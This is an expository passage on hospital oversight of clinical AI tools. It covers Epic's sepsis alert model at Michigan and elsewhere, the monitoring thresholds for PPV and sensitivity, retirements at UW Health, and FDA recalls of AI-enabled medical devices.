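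A low PPV can result from successful treatment. If an alert prompts a doctor to treat an infection so early that the patient's organs never begin to fail, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis, and a reviewer counts the alert as false. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* warns of this effect in general terms, and Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call such treatments "confounding medical interventions". Reviewers should therefore record whether treatment began before or after each alert.

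Requiring a minimum sensitivity as well as a minimum PPV would protect patients better than a minimum PPV alone, but the two can conflict. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department that had overestimated how well an earlier rule-based alert performed. A process for triage nurses had also produced so many false alarms when first rolled out that clinicians disengaged. For a new alert, the team set goals in advance of 80% sensitivity and a false positive rate of about 7.2%. The alert's false positive rate was better than the goal, but its sensitivity was only 76%, which the team attributed to a threshold chosen to avoid alert fatigue. A rule that stopped the tool for missing either goal would have ended a reasonable compromise. The hospital should decide beforehand which goal a tool may miss, and by how much.

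### The pause in Epic's sepsis alerts at Michigan

The best-documented suspension took place at the University of Michigan in April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported far more sepsis alerts than usual, at levels that felt "untenable", according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital's clinical AI committee stopped the alerts.

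*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later checked the nurses' impression. The study compared a week shortly before the first COVID-19 case with a week shortly after it at each of four health systems, including Michigan. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of inpatients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

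It is less clear whether the alerts had become less accurate. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe them as spurious and argue that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of these researchers chaired the committee that decided on the suspension. But the alert study did not measure accuracy, and it offers another explanation for why a higher share of patients had alerts. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and may have needed more alerts. The suspension was defensible either way, because even accurate alerts are of little use to nurses who have no time to respond.

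A limit on alert volume might have prompted the same decision slightly earlier. Across the 24 hospitals, the daily share of patients with an alert was 9% or 10% for two months, through the week of the first case. It rose to 11% the next week and 15% the week after. Michigan's figures may have changed at a different time. A minimum PPV could not have worked as quickly, because someone would have had to review hundreds of charts during a pandemic.

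Michigan suspended the model rather than retiring it, although Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decided to "decommission" it. Michigan was using version 1 to trigger alerts again before it moved to version 2 in about November 2024. In their letter's checklist, Finlayson and colleagues recommend temporary deactivation as one response to a new disease. They also recommend that governance committees give clinicians an easy way to report concerns, which is how this problem came to light.

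### The 2021 validation and what followed

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the study that damaged the model's reputation, appeared in June 2021, more than a year after the pause. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, before the pandemic.

| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Hospitalisations with sepsis | 2,552 (7%) |
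| Hospitalisations with an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Sepsis cases the model missed | 1,709 (67%) |
| Sepsis cases it flagged that had not received timely antibiotics | 183 (7%) |
| AUROC | 0.63 |

The model therefore flagged 843 sepsis cases, with a PPV of 12%. That would have exceeded the invented hospital's 10% minimum, even though the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors had also treated most of the 843 in time without the model's help. Only about one alert in 38 identified a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

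The model performed much worse than Epic's information sheet indicated, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, while this study found 0.63. An AUROC of 0.63 is poor by any standard, but the sheet allowed the researchers to show that customers were getting less than they had been led to expect.

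The two results are not fully comparable, because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified it from billing codes and timed its onset by when clinicians intervened. The Michigan team also left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. According to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, Epic objected that the researchers had defined sepsis differently, had not calibrated the model for local patients and had ignored two other studies of the product.

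The difference in definitions that Epic points to explains some of the gap between the two AUROCs, but it does not make the alerts more useful. A model that recognises sepsis after a doctor has ordered antibiotics can score well under Epic's definition without giving the doctor any new information. If the information sheet had described the label more fully, buyers could have known this before any outside study.

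Epic then replaced the model. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that work on the new version had begun in February 2021, four months before the study came out, so the study's publication can't have prompted that work, though earlier criticism or customers' complaints might have. Version 2, released in 2022, uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it to their own patients. Epic says in Becker's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* that hospitals using the update saw more timely alerts and fewer false positives. The 2026 validation supports the claim about false positives, since version 2 had a higher PPV than version 1 at all four health systems.

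Version 1 sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals switched them off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Many other hospitals kept it. Two emergency departments in Texas were still using version 1 in 2023. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that it had a PPV of 7.6% there and gave no alert in 3,180 visits with sepsis. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still on version 1, compared with 95 on version 2. Michigan appears to have kept version 1 for more than three years after its own researchers published that study.

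The delay has some reasonable explanations. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside studies in which the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital could fairly say that Michigan's result might not apply to its own patients, although it would have needed a local test to know. Guidelines also recommend screening inpatients for sepsis, so a hospital that dropped the model had to replace it. A better version from the same vendor provided a replacement, which a critical study could not do.

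### Retirements that hospitals report

Few health systems publish counts of the tools they have stopped using. UW Health reports ten deployments and two retirements, but the retirement count is a poor measure of failure because Liao and colleagues use "retirement" only for tools the hospital no longer needs. They put tools removed for errors or poor performance in a separate category and don't report how many there were. The one tool that UW never deployed performed too poorly in local testing.

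One of UW's tools predicted which days would be busy in an emergency department, so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As average patient numbers grew, the hospital increased its regular daily staffing and no longer needed the call-in shift. The model was still working properly when UW retired it. Accuracy monitoring would not have shown that the model had become unnecessary, so a periodic review should also check whether anyone still acts on the output.

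UC Davis Health has reported only one decommissioned tool. The two systems have reported too few cases to show how often hospitals stop using a tool because it performs poorly, or how long they take to act on poor performance.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

More information is available on medical devices because recalls are public. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), a median of 458 days after authorisation.

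A recall often corrects a device without permanently removing it from the market. Among the 40 recalled devices that Lin and colleagues identified, one had 27 recalls, so its first recall can't have removed it for good. About 75% of the 113 recalls were for software problems, such as a product that could bring up a different patient when a user compared scans. A software update might fix such a fault, but a hospital would need to know whether to suspend the tool until the update arrived.

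Many recalls also had little to do with AI. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of standalone software. Lin and colleagues list reasons such as a short battery life and a probe handle that could crack. The 4.8% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the AI itself fails. It may also be too low, because some faults go unnoticed.

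Missing evidence was more common among the recalled devices.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

A gap in the public record may be a warning to buyers, but the evidence for this is weaker when other characteristics of the devices are considered. After adjusting for them, Ren and colleagues estimate that missing information raises the rate of recall by 39%, with a plausible range from a 16% reduction to a 252% increase. A buyer should treat the gap as a reason to ask for the study, not as a prediction of failure.

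Ren and colleagues also looked at problems reported after sale. Usage problems, such as staff not using the software as the manufacturer expected, affected 12 of the recalled devices, slightly more than software faults (11) or incorrect output (10). Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the usage problems, though the study did not test this.

Besides the recall for missing precautionary statements, Lin and colleagues list one for insufficient documentation of quality procedures. Another recall involved software whose low sensitivity had delayed diagnosis and treatment. Somebody must have compared that sensitivity with an expected figure to call it low. The figure may have come from the manufacturer's submission, but Lin and colleagues do not identify it.

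### What led to each decision

No published case appears to show a hospital withdrawing a clinical AI tool solely because of what it read in a model card or datasheet. The closest cases are the recalls for faulty documentation, but in those the defect was in the document itself.

| Decision | What prompted it | Baseline for judging the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan suspends Epic's alerts, 2020 | Staff complaints | Nurses' usual number of alerts |
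| Epic replaces version 1, 2022 | Unclear; Epic cites a wish to improve the software | Epic's information sheet, in the outside research |
| UW Health rejects a tool before use | Local testing | UW's performance requirements |
| UW Health retires its crowding model | The hospital no longer needed it | The staffing decision it supported |
| A manufacturer recalls a device for low sensitivity | Software fault that delayed diagnosis | Not stated |
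| A manufacturer recalls a device for missing precautions | Fault in the labelling | Labelling requirements, presumably |

Cost does not appear as the main reason in any of these cases, although hospital staff told Kim and colleagues that they had abandoned some tools because of it.

Documents mattered most when someone had new results to compare with them. Epic's information sheet was no help in stopping its sepsis model until researchers tested the model on almost 40,000 hospitalisations. Even then, the AUROC on the sheet could not have served as a ward's minimum standard, because it doesn't give an expected number of correct alerts. A hospital has to take that number from its own approval test and record it with the date, the threshold and the definition of sepsis. Otherwise, the next reviewer who finds 15 correct alerts will have nothing to compare them with.

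The published cases are also a biased sample. Michigan's pause is well known because the committee's chair was a researcher who wrote about it. A hospital that switched off an alert after rereading its model card would have had little reason to publish that. Counting withdrawals also misses cases where documents persuaded a committee not to buy a tool.
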